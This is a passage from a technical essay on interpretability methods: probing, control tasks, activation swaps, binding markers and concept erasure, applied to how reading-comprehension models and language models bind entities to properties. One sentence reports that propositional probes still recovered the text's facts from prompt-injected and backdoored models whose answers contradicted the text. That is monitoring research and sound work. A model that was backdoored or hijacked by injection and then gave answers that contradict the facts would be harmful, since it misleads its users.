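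The two domains also differ in where the facts are encoded. In Alchemy, a probe that reads one beaker's contents from the description of another barely beats the 32.4% baseline, so the information is mostly encoded in the description of the beaker it concerns. In TextWorld, Li and colleagues could read facts about one object from mentions of another (for example, whether the chest is open from mentions of the old key). Using another object's mentions lowered accuracy per entity only from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART and from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5. A hidden state of the form Φ[c] should concern the entity at its own position, so Alchemy fits the predication hypothesis much better than TextWorld.

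The TextWorld results offer some support for treating a relation as a property of one participant. The probe recovered all the relations in 55.5% of states when it used T5's vectors for only one object, and in 54.4% when it used both objects. For BART, the figures were 41.4% with one object and 49.6% with both. The figure for an untrained transformer was 21.9%. The vector for the key can evidently reflect that the key is in the chest, but these results don't show how it encodes the chest.

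These results don't apply directly to the Stanford Reader, which learned everything except its initial word embeddings from cloze questions. The nearest equivalent in the table is the transformer with fine-tuning only, and in Alchemy it did no better than an untrained one. But Alchemy has only 3,657 training examples, about a hundredth the number of CNN questions, so this result doesn't show that the Stanford Reader would fail too.

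### Replacing one beaker's vectors

Probing does not change the network's output, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the encodings to check whether the decoder uses their contents. They used a version of Alchemy with automatically generated text and encoded two texts with the same initial state. The first text ends with beaker 1 being emptied, and the second with beaker 2 being emptied. In the first encoding, they replaced the vectors for beaker 2's description with those from the second. No single text produced the resulting mixture, but it should represent that both beakers are empty.

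The decoder then wrote an instruction. With the mixture, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 16% to 21% for BART and 29% to 38% for T5 with the original encodings. The vectors at a beaker's description therefore influence what the model writes about that beaker. However, Li and colleagues replaced the entire vectors, so the result doesn't show that the decoder uses the directions the probe found.

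### Facts assembled only when a question arrives

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used a similar task, with texts that list objects in seven boxes, then add, remove and move objects, and end with "Box 1 contains the". On the hidden state at the final word, they trained "global" probes to predict which box each object was in, and "local" probes to predict whether it was in the box named at the end. Most of the 100 possible objects never appear in a given text, so a probe could score well just by predicting "not present". Tang and colleagues therefore also computed scores for only the mentioned objects.

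On those objects, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% at every layer, where chance is about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep a running record of all the boxes, but gathers the relevant facts once the text indicates which box matters.

CodeLlama reads from left to right, so its vectors at a box's first description can't reflect later events. The encoders of BART and T5, which Li and colleagues studied, read in both directions, so the CodeLlama experiment isn't a retest of their result. The Stanford Reader, however, can't use CodeLlama's strategy, because its passage encoder never receives the question. If its hidden states contain predicates, they must contain them for every entity a question might be about.

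### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang train it a second time on meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw one of 45 tags at random for each word v in the vocabulary. Calling this tag C(v), the control label at position i is C(x_i), where x_i is the word there. "Applause" might be a preposition every time it occurs. The probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of the probe is

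selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a large pre-trained network built from bidirectional LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on random labels than on real ones.

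Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but the measure has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that had the worst selectivity in the comparison, scoring 74.48% on its control task, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a control task.

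This assumption fails for the Stanford Reader. If an experimenter gives every identifier a random role, a linear probe should learn those roles easily, because the hidden state at a mention retains the identifier. The probe's selectivity would then be low. But reshuffling makes the identifiers independent of the real roles, so the standard control would penalise the probe for a shortcut it couldn't have used to predict them.

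The control has to target the wording around the mention, because that is the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to fit control labels to a particular shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning have a useful effect when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning have this effect more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

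The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones only if it used nothing but position. In the paper's main results, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where chance scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for the Stanford Reader would be to shuffle the roles among mentions with the same neighbouring words.

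High selectivity on the original control task is not enough to show that a representation encodes a property. A hidden state that encoded only the words before and after each entity could give high selectivity for roles, because those words often reveal the role. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents this control task as the baseline and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property.

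### Untrained encoders, word windows and new combinations

Another comparison uses the same probe and labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained bidirectional LSTM over ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on its outputs still predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. A random recurrent network mixes information about each word and its neighbours and preserves much of that information, which a probe can learn to use.

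Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made the same comparison for semantic roles, which are the closest standard labels to predicates applied to entities. The probe had to predict, for example, that a phrase was the agent of a verb. It scored 91.9% on ELMo's first trained layer, 84.4% when the weights above the word embeddings were random, and 81.1% on the word embeddings alone. Most of the accuracy therefore required no learned processing of context. The probe also received vectors for both the verb and the phrase, so even its highest score doesn't show that the phrase's own vector encodes the verb, as the predication hypothesis requires.

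A word-window baseline would separate context words from learned processing more cleanly. The same probe receives the embeddings of the nearest words, each in its own slot:

x_t = [e(w_{t−2}), e(w_{t−1}), e(w_{t+1}), e(w_{t+2})]

If this does as well as h_t, the hidden state may contain only a record of the neighbouring words. The separate slots preserve word order, as in the window-based memory network.

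Holding out combinations of predicate and entity from the probe's training data tests whether the network encodes the two separately. For example, the training data might omit every case in which entity24 received applause, but keep other entities that received applause and other facts about entity24. The probe should succeed on the missing combination if the network encodes the predicate the same way for every entity, but it would have nothing to generalise from if the network used a separate code for each pair. The probe could also succeed by reading a record of nearby words, which would be the same for every entity too, so the window baseline is still needed.

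### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort a probe needs. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. With a probe that they share, the sender can transmit the labels in

L = −Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the sender has to pay for it as well.

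In their "online" code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train a probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything so far, and continue:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels of block i+1 | their hidden states)

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples predicts poorly early on, which lengthens the message. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the length needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

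The choice between accuracy and description length matters most where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe predicted random part-of-speech tags more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a description length of 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

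For semantic roles, the online code took 212 kilobits with the trained layer, 365 with random weights and 381 with word embeddings alone. By this measure, the untrained network was much closer to word embeddings, which carry no context, than to the trained network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues similarly that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because they can easily game either one alone. Description length still doesn't show which property the probe is using, because a record of neighbouring words would also give a short code if those words predict roles simply and reliably.

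### Properties that a network encodes but doesn't need

Even a probe that passes these comparisons may detect information that is irrelevant to the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

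They then probed all the encoders for tense, using target words that were absent from the probe's training data. For a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, the probe scored 82.8% when tense was useless for the encoder's training task and 82.9% when it might have helped, where chance is 50%. The scores in the two conditions were also close for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

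Much of this information came from pre-trained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized another set of these encoders with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The Stanford Reader also started from pre-trained embeddings, so a probe on it might recover information about verbs that the model did not learn from the cloze questions.

The embeddings don't explain everything, because even with random embeddings a probe could still decode the useless property above chance, and about as well as when the property might have helped. Ravichander and colleagues also tested artificial strings, inserting the letter c at random into half of them. The task depended only on the first letter, yet a probe could detect the c well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell as they made the encoder smaller, so the Stanford Reader's small hidden states may retain less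 information that the task doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues note that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have trained a predicate probe on the Stanford Reader. The experiment would need no new kind of data, and the reshuffled identifiers make one of its controls unusually easy to run. It could go as follows.

1. Run a semantic role labeller, a program that finds verbs and their participants, over the CNN passages. Label each entity mention with its verb and role. In the siege article, "entity47, also suspected in the slaying of a police officer, stormed" the supermarket, so this mention gets the label "storm, agent".
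2. Keep 100 verbs and two roles for each, which gives 200 labels, and sample them equally often. Otherwise "say, agent" would probably dominate. Check a sample of the labels by hand.
3. Put whole articles in either the training or the test set, since several questions often share a passage. Then assign identifiers so that every combination of an identifier and a label in the test set is new, while the probe has met each identifier and each label separately. The experimenter chooses the assignment, so this costs no data.
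4. Encode the passages with the trained reader and fit a linear probe to h_t at the mentions.
5. Fit the same probe to the identifier alone, to a window of two words on either side, and to an untrained encoder with the trained reader's word embeddings. Also fit it to h_t with the labels shuffled among mentions that have the same neighbours. Report accuracy and description length for each.

Mentions like entity47 in step 1 matter most, because nine words separate entity47 from "stormed" and a short window doesn't include the verb. The experimenter should score such mentions separately and include enough passive sentences that word order doesn't reveal the entity's role.

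The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate possible outcomes. The third column covers mentions whose verb is outside the window. The fourth shows how often the probe predicts the right role when it also predicts the right verb.

| Input to the probe (invented results) | All mentions | Distant verb | Right role | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 7.6 |
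| Window of neighbouring words | 58% | 6% | 80% | 3.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 60% | 12% | 80% | 3.5 |
| Trained reader, favourable result | 80% | 61% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Trained reader, unfavourable result | 64% | 14% | 82% | 3.1 |

A probe would provide good evidence that h_t contains a predicate in linear form alongside the identifier if it could use the trained reader's hidden states to identify verbs too distant to fall within the window, and to distinguish the entity that acts from the one acted on. Because every combination in the test set is new, the probe would also need to have found a code for the predicate that works across entities.

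In the unfavourable result, the reader's 64% accuracy is barely higher than that of the window and the untrained encoder, and nearly all of it comes from verbs close by, so a record of neighbouring words would explain it. A paper that reported only the 64% could still present it as a success, because it is more than a hundred times the chance level of 0.5%. The result wouldn't prove that predicates are absent, since a linear probe can miss information in a non-linear form. In Alchemy, for example, Li and colleagues recovered the contents of all the beakers from BART's vectors in 53.5% of cases with a trained decoder, but in only 7.6% with a linear probe. The unfavourable result would, however, count against the hypothesis as Wang and colleagues state it, because their predicate part has to work through inner products.

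A favourable result would need one more comparison, modelled on the work of Ravichander and colleagues. The experimenter could train a second reader on the same passages to name the entity mentioned most often, a task where roles don't help, and fit the same probe to it. If the probe recovered the predicates equally well from the second reader, answering cloze questions would not be the reason that the first reader encodes them. Even a large difference between the two readers wouldn't show that the Stanford Reader's attention uses the predicate. Testing that would require changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the answer.

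## Swapping activations to test which entity a property belongs to

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, experimenters usually run the network on two inputs, copy part of a hidden state from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the answer changes to the one the copied part implies, the network uses that information. If the answer stays the same, the network either doesn't use that part or has the same information somewhere else.

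Li and colleagues swapped the activations for the complete description of a beaker. A test of binding needs a finer swap that moves either the entity or the property, but not both.

### Reshuffling the identifiers

The simplest version of this test changes only the input. In the 2016 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues predicted that reshuffling the identifiers would leave the reader's attention unchanged, because the reader was trained under this reshuffling. They wrote the prediction as h_q · h_t = h_q · h′_t, where h′_t is the hidden state at the same position after the reshuffle.

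With the same h_q on both sides, the equation makes sense only for questions that name no entity. Suppose the question is "X received a rousing applause from entity52" and the reshuffle turns entity52 into entity31 throughout the passage. The question now asks about applause from someone else, or from nobody in the passage, and a good reader's attention should change. The experimenter therefore has to relabel the question as well. If π is the new assignment of identifiers, the prediction is

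α_t(π(p), π(q)) = α_t(p, q) at every position t

and the answer should change from a to π(a). Attention weights are better to compare than the scores behind them, because adding the same number to every score doesn't affect the softmax. A convenient measure is half the sum of |α_t − α′_t| over all positions, which is the share of the attention that moves.

The reader learned its 550 or so identifier embeddings from finite data, so even the full reshuffle will shift attention slightly. For comparison, the experimenter could relabel only the question, replacing entity52 with another entity from the passage. If this shifts attention no more than the full reshuffle does, the reader probably does not use the second entity in the question. The test suits only a reader trained with random reshuffling, not one trained on identifiers numbered by first appearance.

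Passing this test would show that the reader treats identifiers as interchangeable, but not how it does so. The Attention Sum Reader could pass even if its hidden states had no entity part. A Stanford Reader that stored a second code for identifiers among its predicates could also pass, because the codes in the passage and the question would change together.

### Exchanging the entity parts of two mentions

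The proposed division into predicate and entity makes a more specific prediction about changes to the hidden states. Take the sentence "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause" and the question of who received applause. Let P be the projection onto the plane spanned by the output embeddings of the two entities, so that P h is the part of h that lies in this plane. The experimenter exchanges these parts between the two mentions:

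h′₂₄ = h₂₄ − P h₂₄ + P h₅₂

h′₅₂ = h₅₂ − P h₅₂ + P h₂₄

Projecting onto the span of all the output embeddings would be riskier, because that span may cover all 128 dimensions, and the swap would then exchange the entire hidden states.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, the swap changes the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The properties stay in place, so the attention weights are still 0.73 and 0.27. But the position with most of the attention now points to entity52, so the Stanford Reader should answer entity52, even though entity24 received the applause in the passage.

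The table gives the predictions for this swap and two others, with the Attention Sum Reader for comparison.

| Exchanged between the mentions | Stanford Reader's attention | Stanford Reader's answer | Attention Sum Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | mostly at entity24's position | entity24 | entity24 |
| Entity parts | unchanged | entity52 | entity24 |
| Everything except the entity parts | moves to entity52's position | entity52 | entity52 |
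| Whole hidden states | moves to entity52's position | entity24 | entity52 |

Swapping whole hidden states between positions can't change the Stanford Reader's answer, whatever the states contain, because the reader sums the same vectors with the same weights in a different order. The Attention Sum Reader's answer does change, because it looks up the identifier by position.

The changed answer in the second row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap exchanges the inner products with the two output embeddings by construction. If the attention stays the same, the answer has to change. With the average products that Wang and colleagues measured, entity24's score would fall from about 7.6 to 2.5 and entity52's would rise by the same amount. The only uncertainty is whether the attention changes, which depends on whether W h_q has a component in the plane, so an experimenter should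 record the attention along with the answer.

Copying hidden states between passages would be a better test for the predicate. The first passage could be the earlier sentence in which a clause about a training camp separates entity24 from "received a rousing applause", and the second could be the same sentence with "gave" in place of "received". The experimenter would copy only the hidden state at entity24 from the second passage into the first. The words next to entity24 are the same in both passages, so if the reader's attention to entity24 for the question "who received applause" then falls, the hidden state there must have reflected the distant verb, and the reader must have used it. If nothing changes, any information about the applause that the reader relied on was elsewhere.

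Wang and colleagues do not report the reshuffling test or the exchange of entity parts. Entities usually occur more than once in real CNN passages, so the exchange would also have to cover every mention that receives attention.

### Swaps between pairs in a language model

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) ran similar experiments on transformer language models in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, mainly using a task they call CAPITALS. For example, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then has to name the city where Bob lives. It must recall that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can link Bob to Thailand only from the text.

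They propose that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared binding ID. The activations at "Alice" would contain Alice and the ID 0, and those at "France" would contain France and the same ID. Bob and Thailand would share the ID 1. To answer a question about Alice, the model would retrieve the country with the matching ID.

If this is right, replacing the activations at one country should replace that country and nothing else, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. For example, with a second text that begins by placing Carol in the capital of Italy, they would copy the activations at "Italy" from every layer over those at "France" and keep the original text's other activations fixed. After this swap, LLaMA-30B favoured Rome for questions about Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol",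 the model matched Carol with Rome and gave all the candidate cities roughly equal probabilities for a question about Alice.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because LLaMA processes text from left to right and the activations at "Alice" can't reflect a country that comes later. But the activations at "Italy" could have encoded Carol, and if the model had relied on that, it would not have linked the copied country to Alice so readily. It linked them because Italy, like Alice, came from the first pair in its context.

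Feng and Steinhardt also changed the apparent positions of activations without changing their contents, which is possible because LLaMA applies position information within each attention layer. Gradually moving the two names past each other had almost no effect. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of which person the text had placed in it. They treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct their accuracy figures for it by subtracting each answer's median log probability.

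### Markers that can be added and subtracted

Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the marker is a vector added to the activation. On this account, the activations for a country a in pair k are

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the marker. The difference b(1) − b(0) can be estimated by subtracting the average activation at first countries from the average at second countries, so that the countries themselves cancel out. They used 500 samples. Adding the difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their markers. Names have their own marker vectors, which can be exchanged in the same way.

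| Intervention | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' markers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct here if it matches the original text. With two possible answers, damage to the network would lower accuracy to about 50%. An accuracy near 0% means that the model gives the other person's city almost every time. Exchanging both sets of markers restores the original matches, which would be hard to explain if the interventions only damaged the network.

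The changed matches also affect further reasoning. In one version, the question lists which colour the resident of each of four cities likes, and the model has to get from Elizabeth to France to Paris to a colour. LLaMA-65B was right 73% and 79% of the time for the two people. Swapping either set of markers lowered accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both restored it to 71% and 77%.

The model appears to use much the same markers in other tasks. On a three-pair version of CAPITALS, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the markers with differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own markers, 80% with markers from sentences about favourite foods, and 71% with markers from sentences about coloured shapes, but only 47% with markers from a task with sentence-long biographies. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the chance level of 33%.

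The markers do not need to be at right angles either. Linear combinations of them also worked as markers, as long as the two in use were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell towards 50%. Evidently the model only needs to be able to distinguish the markers, which is a weaker requirement than the strict orthogonality in the reader hypothesis.

Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. They built all their texts from templates, mostly with two or three pairs and the same relation throughout. CAPITALS therefore tests whether the activations encode which country belongs to which person, but not whether they distinguish living in a country from, say, having left it.

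They extended the test to statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Swapping the markers again reversed the answers, with at most 3% remaining correct. But each test kept one term fixed, for example by making both people Italian, so the model only had to match the other two. The experiment doesn't show how a model represents a relation when all three terms vary, the harder case raised by "received applause from entity52".

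They also found an exception that is closer to what Wang and colleagues proposed. In a multiple-choice task, a text assigns letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative" and then gives a film review, and the model, Tulu-13B, has to answer with the right letter. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations between two texts with the letters swapped, but only at the end of each option's word and the space after it. These tokens were identical in both texts, yet copying their activations was enough to reverse the letters almost completely.

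The activations there must have contained the letter together with the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. A hidden state that represents Φ[c] would similarly hold both parts of the statement at one position.

### From shared markers to propositions

If the members of a pair have similar markers, it should be possible to read out the pairs as statements. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) does this. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", ordinary probes first identify "Greg" and "Laura" as names and "nurse" and "physicist" as occupations. The method then matches each occupation to a name and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). If the text said where Greg lives, the output would be something like LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

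The matching uses a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which the activations at "Greg" and "nurse" are similar but those at "Greg" and "physicist" are not. To find it, Feng and colleagues measure F(x, y), how strongly the model links a name to an attribute when a small change x is added to the name's activation and y to the attribute's. The matrix of second derivatives ∂²F/∂x_i∂y_j, which is part of the Hessian, isolates the effect that the two changes have only in combination. The directions with the largest singular values in this matrix matter most for binding. The subspace is therefore based on how the model responds to interventions, not just on correlations in its activations.

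They score the results by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both the extracted and correct sets by the number in either. If a text states four facts and the method extracts three of them plus a false one, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The method scored within 10% of prompting the model for the facts. It was trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

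According to the 2024 version of the paper, the tests cover only a finite set of predicates and properties. The type of attribute determines the predicate, so an occupation linked to Greg becomes WorksAs. Attribute type would not distinguish the two people in the applause sentence, who are linked to the same word and differ only in their roles. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless cites this work as an example of interpreting a network through propositions instead of isolated concepts.

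Feng and colleagues also tested prompt injections, backdoored models, and gender bias, all of which led to answers that contradicted the text. The extracted propositions still matched the text, so the activations contained facts that the answers contradicted.

### Markers based on order

The experiments so far don't show what the markers represent. The markers might be arbitrary labels, or simply count pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found evidence for counting. They gave models texts describing seven objects in seven boxes, for example "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked what one of the boxes contained.

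Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to activations at the box's name in the question, it found a direction in the middle layers of Llama2-7B that followed the order in which the boxes had appeared. Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, and larger steps produced objects from later in the list. The steps did not match the list exactly. In one example, six successive step sizes gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, which repeats the map and skips the coat.

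Dai and colleagues added filler phrases of different lengths before the list and found that the value along this direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length, so the direction does not simply record a word's distance from the start of the text. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving activations has little effect. A model can assign the marker "second pair" while it reads and then keep that marker even if an experimenter changes the apparent position.

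In another version, the text lists the objects and boxes in order without saying that any object is in a box. The same direction still gave strongly correlated values for an object and the box at the same place in the list. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little about the relation. A model can use order to find the right object without representing that the object is *in* the box. They did not study how different predicates affect the direction, and they looked only at activations in the question, so their results don't show how the model assigns order while reading the list.

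### More than one route to the answer

Counting works well for short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models also use two other mechanisms. The paper's swaps copy the activation at the final word of the question, just before the model retrieves the answer.

In the main example's original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The copied activation could lead to three different answers in the original text.

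| What the copied activation identifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The second group in the list | jam |
| The person named in the question, Ann | ale |
| The answer itself, pie | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these routes positional, lexical and reflexive. Without the swap, all three give the answer "tea", so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

With 20 groups, gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, the positional route accounted for only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the predicted position, so the model still seemed to encode the order approximately. The lexical and reflexive routes were more precise there. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the team ran all ten tasks on only two of them.

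The reflexive route needed another control, because copying the answer itself would have the same effect as copying a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to say that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the original text. Swapping activations at the layer just before retrieval no longer produced the second text's answer, but swapping them one layer later produced "cod". The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer that the model could follow only if the word was in the original text.

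They also fitted a simple formula to the effects of the swaps, with a broad peak around the predicted position and sharp peaks for the other two routes. The formula scored 0.95 against the model's outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Adding filler text weakened the lexical route. With 10,000 words or word pieces of filler, positional information was almost absent for most groups in the first half of the list.

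Evidence that a model uses order to connect two names with two countries is a poor guide to how a network would distinguish 26 people and places in a CNN article.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace that represents relational bindings, and intervening in it changes the model's answers. The interventions still worked in the same way when the paper permuted the later mentions of things in a text but kept their introductions fixed, which suggests that the model uses the order of introduction. The location of the subspace varies between contexts, but the mappings between these locations follow a consistent pattern. A direction found in one set of texts therefore may not work unchanged in another.

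Tang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, like the smaller CodeLlama, does not consistently encode the contents of all boxes at the final word. If such models gather the facts only when asked a question, shared markers are useful mainly for finding those facts.

### Identifiers supplied and markers assigned

The Stanford Reader's input already labels each entity, whereas a language model gets ordinary words and has to create any further markers itself.

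A transformer has many attention layers, so it can find a property in one step and use its marker to find the matching entity in another. The Stanford Reader has only one attention step. If "applause" and entity24 shared a marker but were represented at different positions, the reader would have no later step in which to match them. It can use the connection only if its recurrent network brings the property and the identifier together at one position.

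The binding vectors in language models solve a problem that arises when the predicate and the entity are at separate positions, so they are not evidence that the Stanford Reader has a predicate part and an entity part. Direct binding in the multiple-choice task is a closer parallel, but it was found in a much larger pre-trained network, on a single artificial task.

The averaging method does carry over, and reshuffling makes it especially clean. Take the average hidden state at mentions of entity52, over many passages, and subtract the average at mentions of entity24:

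Δ = mean(h_t at entity52) − mean(h_t at entity24)

Since the identifiers are assigned at random, both averages cover the same mix of contexts, and the predicates should cancel in Δ. The experimenter could then add Δ at entity24 and subtract it at entity52 in the applause sentence. The plane of output embeddings contains only the identifier information that the reader uses to score candidates, while Δ would also include any that the attention might use. If the attention stayed the same and the answer changed to entity52, this would be much better evidence that the reader matches the question to a property, whichever entity has it. Random vectors of the same length would be the control, as they were for Feng and Steinhardt.

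The reader would have to assign a marker itself to pronouns, such as the "he" that refers to the gunman in the siege article. An experimenter could add a difference like Δ to the recurrent network's state at the earlier mention of the gunman, entity47, so that it resembled the state for another entity, and then recompute all the later states. If the hidden state at "he" switched to the new entity, the reader would have carried the pointer forward from the mention. Repeating this with nearer mentions of other people would show whether the pointer follows the pronoun's referent or just the most recent name.

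## Removing or steering a subspace

An experimenter can delete part of a hidden state instead of swapping it, which tests whether the network needs the information in that part. They can also steer the network by adding a chosen vector, as Feng and Steinhardt did with their markers.

### Deleting a direction and adding one

Suppose the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Then UUᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace. Subtracting it leaves

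h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, take h = (3, 1) and delete the diagonal direction u = (0.71, 0.71). The inner product of h and u is 2.83, so the part along u is (2, 2), and what remains is (1, −1).

The effect on the rest of the network depends on which directions it uses. The inner product with (1, 1) falls from 4 to 0, while the one with (1, −1) stays at 2. The one with (1, 0), which is neither parallel nor orthogonal to u, falls from 3 to 1. Deletion therefore leaves unchanged only readouts orthogonal to the deleted subspace, which is why the hypothesis requires S and E to be orthogonal.

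Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state:

h′ = h + c r

Here r is a direction of length 1 and c is the strength of the push. With r = u and c = −2.83, the push turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), as deletion does. But it overshoots on (2, 0), giving (0, −2) where deletion gives (1, −1), because deletion removes only as much of the direction as each hidden state has.

### Choosing what to remove

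Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, use probes to choose which directions to remove. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the directions it uses, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The network then computes its output from the reduced hidden states. They apply this to BERT just before its word-prediction layer. With nothing removed, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly.

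| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

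A probe can find phrase starts quite well, but removing that information at this layer doesn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property worsened word prediction.

The random control matters most for grammatical dependency. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions does nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the layer after the ablation. For dependency, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

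This method would be too destructive for the Stanford Reader. Each round removes about as many directions as there are labels, so with 26 identifiers, five rounds could remove all 128 dimensions.

*LEACE* (2023) solves the problem in one step. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. It then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, which it calls least-squares concept erasure:

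r(h) = h − K⁺QK(h − mean)

K rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, Q projects onto the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and K⁺ undoes the rescaling. For k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

A small example shows why the rescaling helps. Let each hidden state be (z + n, n), where z is +1 or −1 depending on the class and n is unrelated information with variance 1. The class averages differ only in the first entry. Plain projection deletes that entry, including its copy of n, and leaves (0, n). Least-squares erasure uses the correlation between the two entries to remove only z, leaving (n, n).

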